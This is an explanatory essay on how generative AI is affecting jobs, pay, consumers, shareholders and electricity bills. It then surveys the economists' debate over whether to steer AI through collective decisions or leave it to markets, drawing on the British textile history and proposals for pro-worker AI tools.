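#### Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer people?

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links official Danish pay records to a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers. Compared with similar non-users, chatbot users saw no measurable effect on their earnings or hours up to December 2024, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Young people's employment in exposed occupations did fall in Denmark, but it fell no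 more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

Chatbots changed workers' tasks more than their pay. At workplaces that promoted AI, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their job, and 98 percent said that chatbots had not affected their earnings, according to Humlum and Vestergaard's summary of the study. But earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for a small group of users who moved to a new occupation than for other workers. These users may already have been advancing in their careers, so AI may not explain all of the difference.

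*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) studies foreign affiliates of multinational companies in a sample covering 41 countries, and uses job advertisements to identify which companies had adopted generative AI. Affiliates of adopters ended up with a smaller share of junior staff, mainly because they employed more senior people. A falling junior share can therefore overstate the harm to beginners, though it still means that new jobs are going to people with experience.

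### Why the studies disagree

Some of the results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. The number of young people working in exposed occupations can fall without raising unemployment, since a graduate whom a firm decides not to hire may take another job or return to college.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can also miss effects that spread across the whole market, so the Danish results cannot rule out such effects. Suppose one of two accountancy firms adopts AI and wins clients from the other, which stops recruiting. The comparison would show the adopter hiring more, even though AI caused the other firm's hiring freeze. If both firms stopped recruiting because they expected AI to do the work soon, the comparison would show no effect. The Danish results also end in December 2024, before AI systems could do the long tasks they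 can do now.

Comparing occupations avoids that problem but creates another, because the occupations exposed to AI have other things in common. They tend to be office jobs that suit graduates and can be done remotely, and many employers in these fields overhired during the pandemic. SIEPR cites two papers which find that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after interest rates rose but before ChatGPT came out. SIEPR considers AI a more plausible cause from 2024 onwards, when the models were better and more firms used them.

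Researchers disagree about which jobs are exposed to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of the field, notes that several clerical occupations rank high on measures of what AI could do but low on measures of how much people use it. Sample size is also a problem. The Current Population Survey covers around 100,000 people, so it includes few 22-to-25-year-olds in any one exposed occupation. The ADP sample is large enough to study groups this small, but it is less representative.

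These differences leave the cause uncertain, but American payroll data, American household data and French data all show slower hiring of young people into exposed occupations. Young people's employment in such occupations also fell in Denmark. None of these studies finds a general loss of jobs among experienced workers.

Workers' own accounts also suggest that few have lost jobs to AI. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9 percent reported an AI-related promotion and 6 percent a job that had not existed before AI. Three percent of the American workforce would still be close to 5 million people, but the estimate rests on fewer than 40 respondents, who may not know why their employer let them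 go. Companies' explanations are not much better evidence, because executives who cut jobs after hiring too many people have good reason to credit AI.

### The American job market in November 2026

American payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, although analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000. Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). A year earlier it had been 4.5 percent, according to Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). Hourly pay rose by 3.0 percent over the year and prices by 3.7 percent, so an hour's work bought about 0.7 percent less.

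Employment and unemployment could both fall because the labour force was shrinking. It lost about 178,000 people in November and a million over the year, as the population aged and fewer immigrants arrived. With fewer people looking for work, employers can add few or no jobs without raising unemployment.

This evidence doesn't show whether AI is reducing employment. An effect as small as the 0.1 points that Atkinson and Yamco calculated could not be distinguished from the unemployment rate's normal monthly changes. The rate also falls when graduates stop looking for work. But weak payroll growth doesn't prove that AI is doing harm either, since retirement and lower immigration can cause it on their own. AI also adds some jobs to the same statistics, because spending on data centres supports construction and manufacturing. Pay lagged behind inflation across the economy, while the payroll data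 show only small differences in pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI.

Longer trends are just as hard to interpret. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace, according to research by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

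Other national data show little sign of upheaval. Of the 12 indicators in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), seven showed no evidence of an AI transformation as of May. Brookings reports that the mix of occupations has been changing about as fast as it did in the early years of commercial computing and of the internet.

### Consumers, shareholders and labour's share

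Many people use AI for free, so much of its benefit does not appear in national income. Economists try to measure this benefit as consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), they multiplied this by 82 million users and 12 months to estimate a consumer surplus of about $97 billion for 2024. The leading developers' American revenue from generative AI that year was about $7 billion.

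The estimate is rough because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Even if the true figure were half as large, consumers would have gained several times the developers' revenue. The gains are uneven, however, and people who do not use AI benefit only if it makes other goods cheaper or better.

AI also saves time at work, but workers do not necessarily share the gains. SIEPR describes a call centre where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent overall and about 30 percent among novices, but did not raise it among the most skilled agents. If pay stays the same, as it did for chatbot users in Denmark, the benefit goes to employers or their customers.

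Profits that employers and AI companies keep belong to their shareholders. The Federal Reserve's *Survey of Consumer Finances* found that about 58 percent of American families owned some shares in 2022, many of them only through retirement accounts. In 2025, the richest 1 percent of households held about half of all household-owned shares, the richest 10 percent held nearly nine-tenths, and the poorer half held about 1 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*.

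Suppose AI adds $1 trillion to the value of these holdings and AI shares are distributed like other shares. The richest 1 percent would gain about $370,000 per household, and the poorer half about $150 per household. Losses follow the same distribution, so the sharp fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 will have cost the richest households most.

Labour's share of income is low, but AI is unlikely to be the main reason. In the third quarter of 2025, workers received 53.8 percent of the output of American nonfarm businesses, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. (Autor and Kausik's figure of 58.4 percent for 2019 comes from a different measure.) The long decline started well before generative AI, and profits in any industry can add to it. If output per hour grew in 2026 while hourly pay fell behind prices, labour's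 share has probably fallen further, whatever the cause.

### Electricity bills and local budgets

Some of AI's costs fall on people who neither use it nor work with it. A data centre can lower or raise its neighbours' electricity prices, depending on whether the grid has spare capacity. Suppose a grid costs 100 a year to run and delivers 100 units of power, so customers pay 1 per unit. If a data centre buys another 25 units and the grid needs no expansion, the price falls to 0.80. If the grid has to spend another 40 a year on new lines and power stations, the price rises to 1.12 unless the data centre pays for the expansion.

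PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor calculated that current and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for the year from June 2025, nearly two-thirds of the total. The Pew Research Center, in *What we know about energy use at U.S. data centers amid the AI boom* (2025), cites expected increases in the average household bill of $16 a month in Ohio and $18 in western Maryland.

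Across the country as a whole, however, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices* (2025) that inflation-adjusted electricity prices tended to fall between 2019 and 2024 in the states where demand grew fastest. This is a poor guide to how the next large AI data centres will affect bills, because the period mostly predates the largest ones and spare capacity runs out.

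Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, shows how local and state budgets can fare differently. In five counties and cities with established data centres, the industry supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission. A sales-tax exemption saved the companies $928 million in the 2023 financial year, most of which would otherwise have gone to the state. The commission found that households were not yet subsidising data centres' electricity, but projected that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical bill by 2040. A county can therefore gain from a data centre while people elsewhere in the state help to pay for it. Governments can change that split through the taxes and electricity rates they set for data centres.

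### Workers outside rich countries

Much less evidence exists for the countries where most of the world's workers live. The International Labour Organization's *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025) estimates that 34 percent of jobs in high-income countries are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, compared with 11 percent in low-income countries. Lower exposure protects farmers and street traders from displacement, but it also limits how much AI can raise their output. Call-centre and back-office workers who serve foreign clients face greater risks. A trial in Kenya suggests that access to AI does not guarantee a gain. When researchers gave small entrepreneurs an AI assistant, SIEPR reports, the weaker ones earned lower revenues and profits than similar entrepreneurs without it, because they followed generic advice that did not suit their businesses. Stronger entrepreneurs picked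 out more useful suggestions. AI has also created work in poorer countries, some of it badly paid. In 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour.

### Gains and losses by group

| Group | Effect so far | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations | Fewer openings | Good for slower hiring; weak for the national size of the effect and for AI as the cause |
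| Experienced workers in exposed occupations | No general loss of jobs; small gains where AI is a complement | Fairly good for the absence of a large loss; suggestive for the gains |
| Employees who use AI | New tasks and often higher output, but little change in pay | Good for Denmark up to 2024; limited since |
| People laid off because of AI | Probably large and lasting losses | Good from earlier mass layoffs; weak on how many people AI has displaced |
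| Consumers who use AI | Gain | Good for the direction; rough for the amount |
| Shareholders | Gains and losses both fall mainly on the richest tenth | Good for who owns shares; the amounts change with the market |
| Households on grids short of capacity | Higher electricity bills | Fairly good for the PJM region; earlier national data show no general rise |
| Places with many data centres | More local revenue, partly offset by state tax exemptions | Good for Virginia; other places vary |
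| Workers in poorer countries | Mixed | Weak |

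## The case for collective decisions and the case for markets

Firms, investors and customers made most of the decisions behind these gains and losses. In July 2026 economists argued in public over whether to keep leaving those decisions to them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham had organised a short statement called "We Must Act Now". The signatories said that AI may become far more powerful within ten years and could then transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They wanted economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the change and build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" towards complementing people and benefiting society.

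More than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, initially signed the statement, and nearly 2,000 had signed within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The economists ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* that dozens of people from the technology industry also signed. They included Eric Schmidt, the investor Vinod Khosla, Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. So many people could agree because the statement was neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *‘We are driving in the fog’*. Signatories might have had in mind anything from better statistics to a tax on software.

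Most of the objections to the open letter were about the word "steer". John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution complained that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. The economist David Henderson wrote in *This is something* that the word sounded to him like government control. Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, declined to sign and published his own version. His *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026) replaces the call to steer AI with a call to build the capacity to "respond quickly and effectively to the challenges it will bring". Daron Acemoglu did sign, but only after the organisers had let him help revise the text, and said that steering AI "must be a first priority".

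The participants in this exchange disagreed about whether a government should try to influence the technology in advance or wait and deal with the consequences. None of them argued for ignoring people who lose their jobs.

### The British textile workers

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, both economists at MIT, make the historical argument for collective decisions in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). It runs roughly as follows:

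1. New machines raise most people's pay only if they also create enough work for people, and if workers have the power to claim part of the gain.
2. Business owners who choose machines without any outside pressure tend to choose too much automation and surveillance.
3. A few large companies now choose the direction of AI.
4. Voters and workers therefore need enough power to change that direction and to share in the proceeds.

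In *It’s time to rechart the course of technology*, an excerpt from the book, Acemoglu and Johnson want laws, incentives and public pressure to push private firms towards tools that help workers. They do not call for a state plan, and they accept that government "cannot be the nerve center of innovation".

The main example is British cotton, which Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) examine in detail in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, powered machines had cut that to 300 hours. Many displaced spinners did well at first, because the cheap yarn needed weaving and weavers still worked by hand at home. Then factories began to install power looms. A handloom weaver's weekly earnings fell from about 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, and real wages in the trade more than halved. The cotton industry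 had grown from about 1 percent of British output in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 percent by 1811–13. But factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, so most of the country's 240,000 handloom weavers had no better job to move to. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together.

The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying that it could.

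Nobody seriously disputes that the weavers were ruined, but there is disagreement about the cause and about how typical their experience was. Acemoglu and Johnson's own figures suggest that power looms were not the only cause. Average pay in the cotton industry had dropped from 200 pence to 150 by 1815, while factory pay hardly moved. Yet in 1813 Britain had only about 2,400 power looms. It had some 212,000 handloom weavers, nearly twice as many as in 1788. Weaving was easy to learn, and overcrowding probably explains much of the early fall in pay. Power looms better explain why pay never recovered.

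Wages in the wider economy are less certain. Acemoglu and Johnson consider them largely flat until at least the 1820s, but the estimates they cite for real wage growth between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 to 40 percent, depending on the wage and price series. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economics writer Noah Smith quotes the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that real wages rose by about 12 percent between 1770 and 1820 and output per worker by about 16 percent. By those figures, workers received most of the gain, but the gain was small. Crafts also found that the share of income going to profits rose from 17 percent in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, mainly at the expense of landlords.

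Smith adds that Chinese garment workers used later versions of the same machines while their wages soared. They had neither free elections nor independent unions, so wages can evidently rise without workers having political power. Acemoglu and Johnson could answer that the Chinese factories offered farm workers something better than farming, whereas British power looms took work from an established trade. That answer is reasonable, but it explains the different outcomes by the supply of new work more than by politics.

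In *History Already Tells Us the Future of AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson credit democracy and legal trade unions with changing the outcome in Britain. By their own account, though, pay began to improve in the 1830s, when the railways created new jobs, and prosperity was widely shared from about 1850. Parliament did not give large numbers of urban working men the vote until 1867, or give unions secure legal status until 1871. Political reform may well have helped workers keep and extend their gains, but it came too late to have started them.

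Smith's most damaging point is that he could not find one example of the remedy in the book, a case where a union or government pushed a company towards a different technology for the workers' benefit. The unions that Acemoglu and Johnson praise for their conduct in the 1960s won training on machines that employers had already chosen.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, is more sympathetic. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, he accepts that powerful people choose the direction of technology and that their choices can harm others. He rejects the assumptions that AI will bring only small gains in productivity and that employers will adopt it without thinking about the long-term value of their staff's knowledge. Reorganising a business around AI is hard, so he expects firms to do it only when the gain is large. This is plausible for large projects, but less so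 for a chatbot that a manager can add to a customer service line in an afternoon.

The history of the cotton industry therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the book draws. A country can grow richer while a trade of several hundred thousand people collapses, and those workers may not get help in their lifetimes.

### Why losers need political power

A second argument needs only that conclusion and makes no claim about the direction of technology. Nothing obliges the winners from automation to compensate people like Carla, the displaced claims clerk. Competition discourages them from doing so voluntarily, because an insurer that kept paying its former clerks would have higher costs than its rivals. Carla will therefore receive compensation only if a law or a contract requires it, and she needs votes or bargaining power to obtain either. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work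 Initiative, workers will need both votes and bargaining power to secure a share of the gains even if AI mainly complements them.

The size of the total gain does not settle how much Carla's loss should count. Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, sets out the usual way to state the problem. In *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy (2024) writes the effect of a small change on social welfare as

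dF = Σ ωᵢ · dVᵢ

where dVᵢ is the gain or loss to person *i* and ωᵢ is the weight that society gives to it. When the AI system cost 10, Ana, the owner, gained 30 and Carla lost 20. With equal weights the change is worth +10. If a dollar matters twice as much to Carla as to Ana, it is worth 30 − 40, or −10. The verdict flips once Carla's weight is more than one and a half times Ana's. Adding up dollars may look neutral, but it gives a billionaire's extra dollar the same weight as a starving person's. Ana has no commercial reason to consider the weights at all, whereas a legislature chooses them, at least implicitly, whenever it sets taxes and benefits.

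Many defenders of markets accept this much. Friedrich Hayek thought a wealthy society could guarantee everyone a minimum income, and Milton Friedman proposed a negative income tax, which would top up the earnings of people on low pay. The argument gives a good reason for a safety net and for workers to have a voice in designing it, but it doesn't support letting anyone else choose Ana's software unless the promised compensation tends not to arrive.

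### Who chooses what AI is for?

Kasy's own argument goes further than compensation. Its premises, as he gives them in the 2024 paper and in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy (2026), are these:

1. An AI system pursues a measurable objective that somebody chose, such as the number of clicks on advertisements.
2. People have conflicting interests, so almost any objective produces winners and losers.
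3. Whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI requires gets to choose the objective. In business, that usually means maximising profit.
4. People should have a say in decisions that shape their lives.
5. Those whom an AI system affects should therefore share control of its objective, and of the resources needed to build it.

Kasy thinks shared control would lead to better results, but he also calls self-determination "a goal in itself". That part of the argument doesn't depend on how democratic control affects growth, just as few people would give up elections for an extra point of GDP.

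One objection to collective decisions about AI is that customers already have a say, because they can refuse to buy. Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's book *The Means of Prediction*, asks why AI needs a political theory when breakfast cereal does not. Kasy replies by comparing AI with the enclosure of common land in England. Developers trained their models on decades of writing, pictures and conversation that people had put online without payment, and now own the resulting models. Autor finds the comparison persuasive. He concedes that the original material is still online, but says this is little comfort to an illustrator or translator whom a model displaces. He also notes that enclosure made farming more productive, though small farmers had almost no say in it.

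Kasy argues that giving people ownership of their data would not solve the problem, because a model learns patterns that apply to everyone. Suppose a health insurer pays volunteers for their medical records and learns to predict a disease from publicly available facts. It can then refuse cover to people at high risk, including those who never shared anything. Even perfect privacy would not prevent this. Under a standard called differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, or about 10 percent if ε is 0.1. People then have little reason to withhold their own records, but the insurer still learns the pattern. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and market-oriented economists also accept externalities as a reason for public rules.

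Another common objection is that AI is too complicated for the public to govern. Autor answers that people can vote on who has the right of way at a crosswalk without being automotive engineers. The comparison works for questions about values, such as whether an employer may screen out applicants who seem likely to join a union. It works less well for questions about how a rule would affect prices or jobs, which even experts often get wrong.

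Kasy's first premise also fits some kinds of AI better than others. An advertising system has a clear objective, and publishing it would tell the public something useful. He told the Stone Center (2025) that the law should require such disclosure as a first step, followed by citizens' councils whose decisions might be binding. But developers train a general-purpose language model to predict text and to produce answers that people rate highly, and knowing this would tell Carla nothing about her prospects. Her job depends on whether her employer buys the model and how the employer uses it, so any say she has would need to include decisions made at her workplace.

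It is also unclear who counts as affected. Carla does, but so do policyholders who would pay less if the insurer automated, and there are far more of them. A vote of everyone affected might well go against her. Autor observes that Kasy does not fully address whether his arguments are specific to AI or apply to concentrated corporate power in general. If they are general, they amount to a case for more democracy throughout the economy, and readers will largely judge them as such.

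### What planners and inventors cannot know

The first argument for markets is that no central office could collect all the knowledge an economy runs on. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that this knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns a particular time and place. Prices make collecting it unnecessary. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without knowing why. Likewise, a claims manager knows which cases are routine and which involve a grieving customer who needs to speak to a person. She can compare the price of an AI system with what it would do in her own office, and no ministry could make that comparison for every office in the country.

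Adam Thierer applies this reasoning to AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes markets as a process of discovery, in which firms try out competing ideas and customers reveal which ones work. He argues that under public ownership or control, officials would have to decide which companies deserve support and which technical approaches to develop. He opposes nationalisation and government stakes in AI companies, and prefers to address concerns about AI through broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

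Hayek's argument depends on prices reflecting real costs. Carla's wage was 40, but she could produce only 20 elsewhere, so Ana could have excellent local knowledge and still make the country poorer by replacing her with a system that used up 30. Workers also have some of the scattered knowledge, and an employer who never asks them will miss it. These are good reasons to correct a price or give staff a voice, but they do not show that an official could pick the right software for Ana's office.

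An invention's future effect on jobs is even harder to know. Noahpinion points out that James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power in 1765, let alone whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but hospitals went on to hire more of them. Noahpinion concludes that a panel set up to favour worker-friendly inventions would hand out rewards and penalties almost at random.

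Smith makes the same complaint about economists. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced employment in American localities, but Smith lists studies from Canada, Spain, Japan and elsewhere in which firms that adopted robots hired more people. Those firms may have taken business from their rivals, since the Spanish study, by Michael Koch and colleagues, also found substantial job losses at firms without robots. Even so, economists still disagree about what robots did to employment after twenty years of use, so forecasts of what AI will do deserve little trust while it is still being developed.

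Some policies can change the direction of technology without a forecast. Smith favours wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income. If the AI system costs Ana 30 and Carla's wage is 40, any subsidy above 10 makes Carla the cheaper choice, and no panel has to classify the software. Smith points out that inventors who can foresee how their work affects labour would then have a reason to consider that effect in their designs. He presents this as an alternative to steering, but it would still steer AI through prices. The knowledge argument is therefore strong against officials approving or rejecting particular uses of AI, but much weaker against general changes in the relative cost of people and machines.

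### Who keeps the value of an innovation?

Defenders of markets also argue that the public already receives nearly all the benefit of new technology. The market-oriented blog Cafe Hayek (2018) calls this one of the most important findings of William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profits in American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators at first capture about 7 percent of the value of an innovation, and that imitation and competition then reduce this profit by about 20 percent a year.

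Suppose an invention is worth 100 a year to society forever, and the inventor earns 7 in the first year and a fifth less each year after that. At a discount rate of about 9 percent a year, the inventor receives 2.2 percent of the total value, which matches Nordhaus's estimate. Customers and everyone else receive the rest. AI seems to fit this pattern so far, since its estimated value to American consumers in 2024 was many times the leading developers' revenue.

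If the estimate is right, discouraging innovators could cost society a great deal. A tax that takes a fifth of the inventor's 2.2 raises 0.44 for every 100 of value. If it deters one average invention in 200, society loses more than the tax collects.

But the estimate does not show that taxes deter inventions. The first projects to disappear would be those that were barely profitable, and a tax only on profit above what an inventor needs to go ahead need not deter any. The 2.2 percent is also low partly because it compares only business profits with all technical progress, including progress that came from public science or from workers who found better ways to do their jobs. And if inventors do keep so little of what they create, private firms will invest too little in invention. That is a market failure, and it is a stronger reason for publicly funding research than for leaving the market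 alone.

A gain to the public as a whole does not compensate Carla either. As one of the insurer's thousands of customers, she might save only a few dollars a year on her policy.

Competition moves the value from inventors to the public. If several vendors sell similar systems, the price falls towards the cost of running them. If several insurers buy them, premiums fall too, and Ana's gain of 30 passes to her customers. This is good for nearly everyone, but it changes who could compensate Carla. Once Ana's extra profit is gone, a tax on it raises nothing, so Carla's compensation has to come from a broad tax on the many people who now pay slightly less for insurance.

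Kasy doubts that AI markets will stay this competitive. Performance improves with scale, and scale costs billions. In one widely used formula, developed at Google DeepMind, the part of a model's prediction error that comes from limited size is inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.34. Making a model ten times as large therefore cuts that part by a little over half. The formula can support Kasy's view, since leaders have to spend enormous sums to stay ahead, but it can also support the view that competition will last, since a rival with a tenth of the scale is much less than ten times worse.

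Kasy's point about online platforms is stronger. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, and the company keeps them by blocking connections to other networks. Phone companies have to connect calls to each other's customers, so anyone can switch. Requiring platforms to do the same would be a collective decision that makes a market work better, and defenders of competition have little reason to oppose it.

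### Competition between countries

A country that restricts AI on its own may give another country the lead. Smith warns that a review panel would delay American companies while their Chinese rivals "would suffer no such delays". Cochrane blames early state direction of industry for killing technology in Europe.

The danger is greatest for limits on building AI. If restrictions drove the leading developers abroad, domestic firms would keep buying AI, but the profits would leave the country, as they did when Ana's vendor was a foreign monopolist. The country would also lose much of its influence over how developers design the next models. An agreement between countries would avoid this, but only if the main rivals joined and kept to it.

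Rules on how employers use AI carry less risk of helping foreign rivals than rules that slow its development. A requirement to give clerks notice, or to negotiate with them, does not stop a laboratory from training a model. Its cost falls on firms that serve customers at home, whose local competitors face the same rule. A call centre that serves foreign clients is more exposed, because the work can move. Gans reports Acemoglu and Johnson's observation that firms in countries with stronger labour institutions made different choices about automation and still compete around the world. German factories, for example, adopted robots while largely keeping their existing workers. This shows that a voice for workers is compatible with industrial success, though not that every such rule is harmless. The objection about foreign rivals should therefore count heavily against proposals to slow development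 but only lightly against most proposals to share its results. Very high taxes on mobile companies fall somewhere in between.

### Can compensation wait?

The most attractive position on the market side is to let firms innovate freely and use some of the proceeds to help those who lose. Whether this works depends first on how large the gain is compared with the loss. The table shows the example of Ana and Carla again, with different amounts of resources used up by the AI system. "Largest affordable leak" is the share of Ana's tax that can be lost to administration and discouraged work before even taxing her whole gain would fail to cover Carla's loss.

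| Cost of running the AI | Ana's gain | Carla's loss | Net gain | Largest affordable leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 20 | +18 | 47% |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | +10 | 33% |
| 18 | 22 | 20 | +2 | 9% |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | −10 | None |

Compensation afterwards is easy to afford when AI is far cheaper than the people it replaces. With so-so automation, funding the compensation may lose more than the net gain, even under an efficient tax system. When the purchase is wasteful, the only remedy is to change Ana's incentives before she buys. How common each case will be depends on how AI develops. If Gans is right that firms adopt it only for large gains, most cases will resemble the top rows.

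Economists had long said that the gains from trade were large enough to compensate the losers, but in practice the losers have received little. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, studied American areas whose industries faced new competition from Chinese imports. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult, while government transfers rose by about $58 per person, making up for about a tenth of the loss.

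Governments can also withdraw benefits after introducing them. The United States enlarged its child tax credit in 2021, and child poverty fell to 5.2 percent on the Census Bureau's broader measure. Congress then let the increase lapse, other pandemic payments ended, and the rate rose to 12.4 percent in 2022. Social Security, by contrast, has lasted since 1935, partly because most voters pay into it and expect to draw from it. A benefit for displaced office workers would have narrower support. If Carla thinks a promised payment of 25 has only an even chance of arriving, it is worth 12.5 to her, less than the 20 she stands to lose. Workers may also lose leverage, because a strike threatens an employer only while the employer needs the strikers. Under near-full automation, people would therefore depend most on transfers when they had the least economic power to demand them.

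Delaying action also does harm. A handloom weaver aged 25 in 1806 would have been 69 by 1850, when Acemoglu and Johnson think prosperity was becoming widespread. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which announced the July statement, Korinek warns that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", because people may have only a few years to adjust to AI, whereas they had decades to adjust to steam and electricity. McAfee doubts that the change will come so fast and thinks existing institutions may cope. The evidence up to late 2026 supports him on the size of the disruption so far, but it is little guide to how fast later changes will come. Helping people afterwards is also hard when the people most likely to have lost out so far are young applicants whom firms never hired.

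These failures are reasons to legislate early about compensation rather than about technology. A law can provide in advance that benefits will rise and last longer if unemployment or long-term earnings losses pass a set level. Such a law costs little if mass displacement never comes, requires no forecast about software, and is close to the capacity for quick response that McAfee asked for. By contrast, if the fears behind an early restriction on AI prove wrong, the country has given up useful technology for nothing. Letting markets run and then compensating people for their losses is defensible if the compensation is already law when the losses begin, but promises to decide later have a poor record.

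Even reliable payments do not answer Kasy's argument, since a person can be fully compensated and still have had no say. The usual market reply is that people express their wishes by leaving, so a clerk who dislikes how one insurer uses AI can work for another. This gives real control to someone with other offers, but much less when every insurer is buying the same system.

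## Steering AI towards tools that make workers more valuable

A government that wants to influence Ana before she buys her AI system has to know which systems to encourage. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes people's skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what they can do. Few technologies clearly pass this test, because expertise is well paid only if it is needed and few people have it. School crossing guards keep children safe, but almost anyone can learn the job in three days, and it typically pays around $40,000 a year. Air traffic controllers do similar work for aircraft and earn about $145,000, because their training takes years.

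Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds, mostly with examples from electrical work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: speeds up workers at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper | Rises or falls | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting: improves a machine already in use | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Rises or falls | Little change |
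| Automation: takes over workers' tasks | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| New-task: creates a need for new expertise | Fibre-optic networks | Rises | Rises |
| Expertise-levelling: lets less expert people do experts' tasks | Clip-on blood oxygen meter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Rises or falls |

A faster tool can leave workers poorer if it lowers the price of their work. Suppose an electrician fits 10 sockets a day at 30 each, and a new tool lets her fit 12. If all electricians buy the tool and the price drops to 27, her daily takings rise from 300 to 324. If instead customers want few extra sockets and the price drops to 22, her takings fall to 264.

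Only technology that creates new tasks counts as clearly pro-worker, because it creates demand for expertise that hardly anyone has yet, so it takes nobody's job. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new work can still pay badly if it is easy to learn, as with most of the 1.5 million jobs that Amazon created between 2000 and 2024. It may also go to people other than those who lost their jobs to automation. Since 1980 automation has mainly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs that require more education.

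### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They need vocational training and a federal certificate to work unsupervised. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for them.

- The **Automator** uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through each repair. Airlines no longer need to pay for expertise, so mechanics' pay falls even if airlines hire more of them. Passengers may get cheaper tickets, and people from worse-paid jobs can now become mechanics.
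- The **Assistant** works with a trained technician, who uploads readings and photographs. It suggests tests and repairs, completes the paperwork and generates practice cases. Technicians can solve rare faults that used to defeat them, but novices can also do work that once required a veteran, so veterans face more competition.
- **Liftoff** teaches aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft and then supports them on the job. Hardly anyone does this work yet, so there are no established workers to lose out.

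Liftoff is the only one of the three that clearly passes, mainly because the space industry is growing and short of mechanics. If the same software taught a trade that already had plenty of experienced workers, it would be expertise-levelling. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that such cases are rare.

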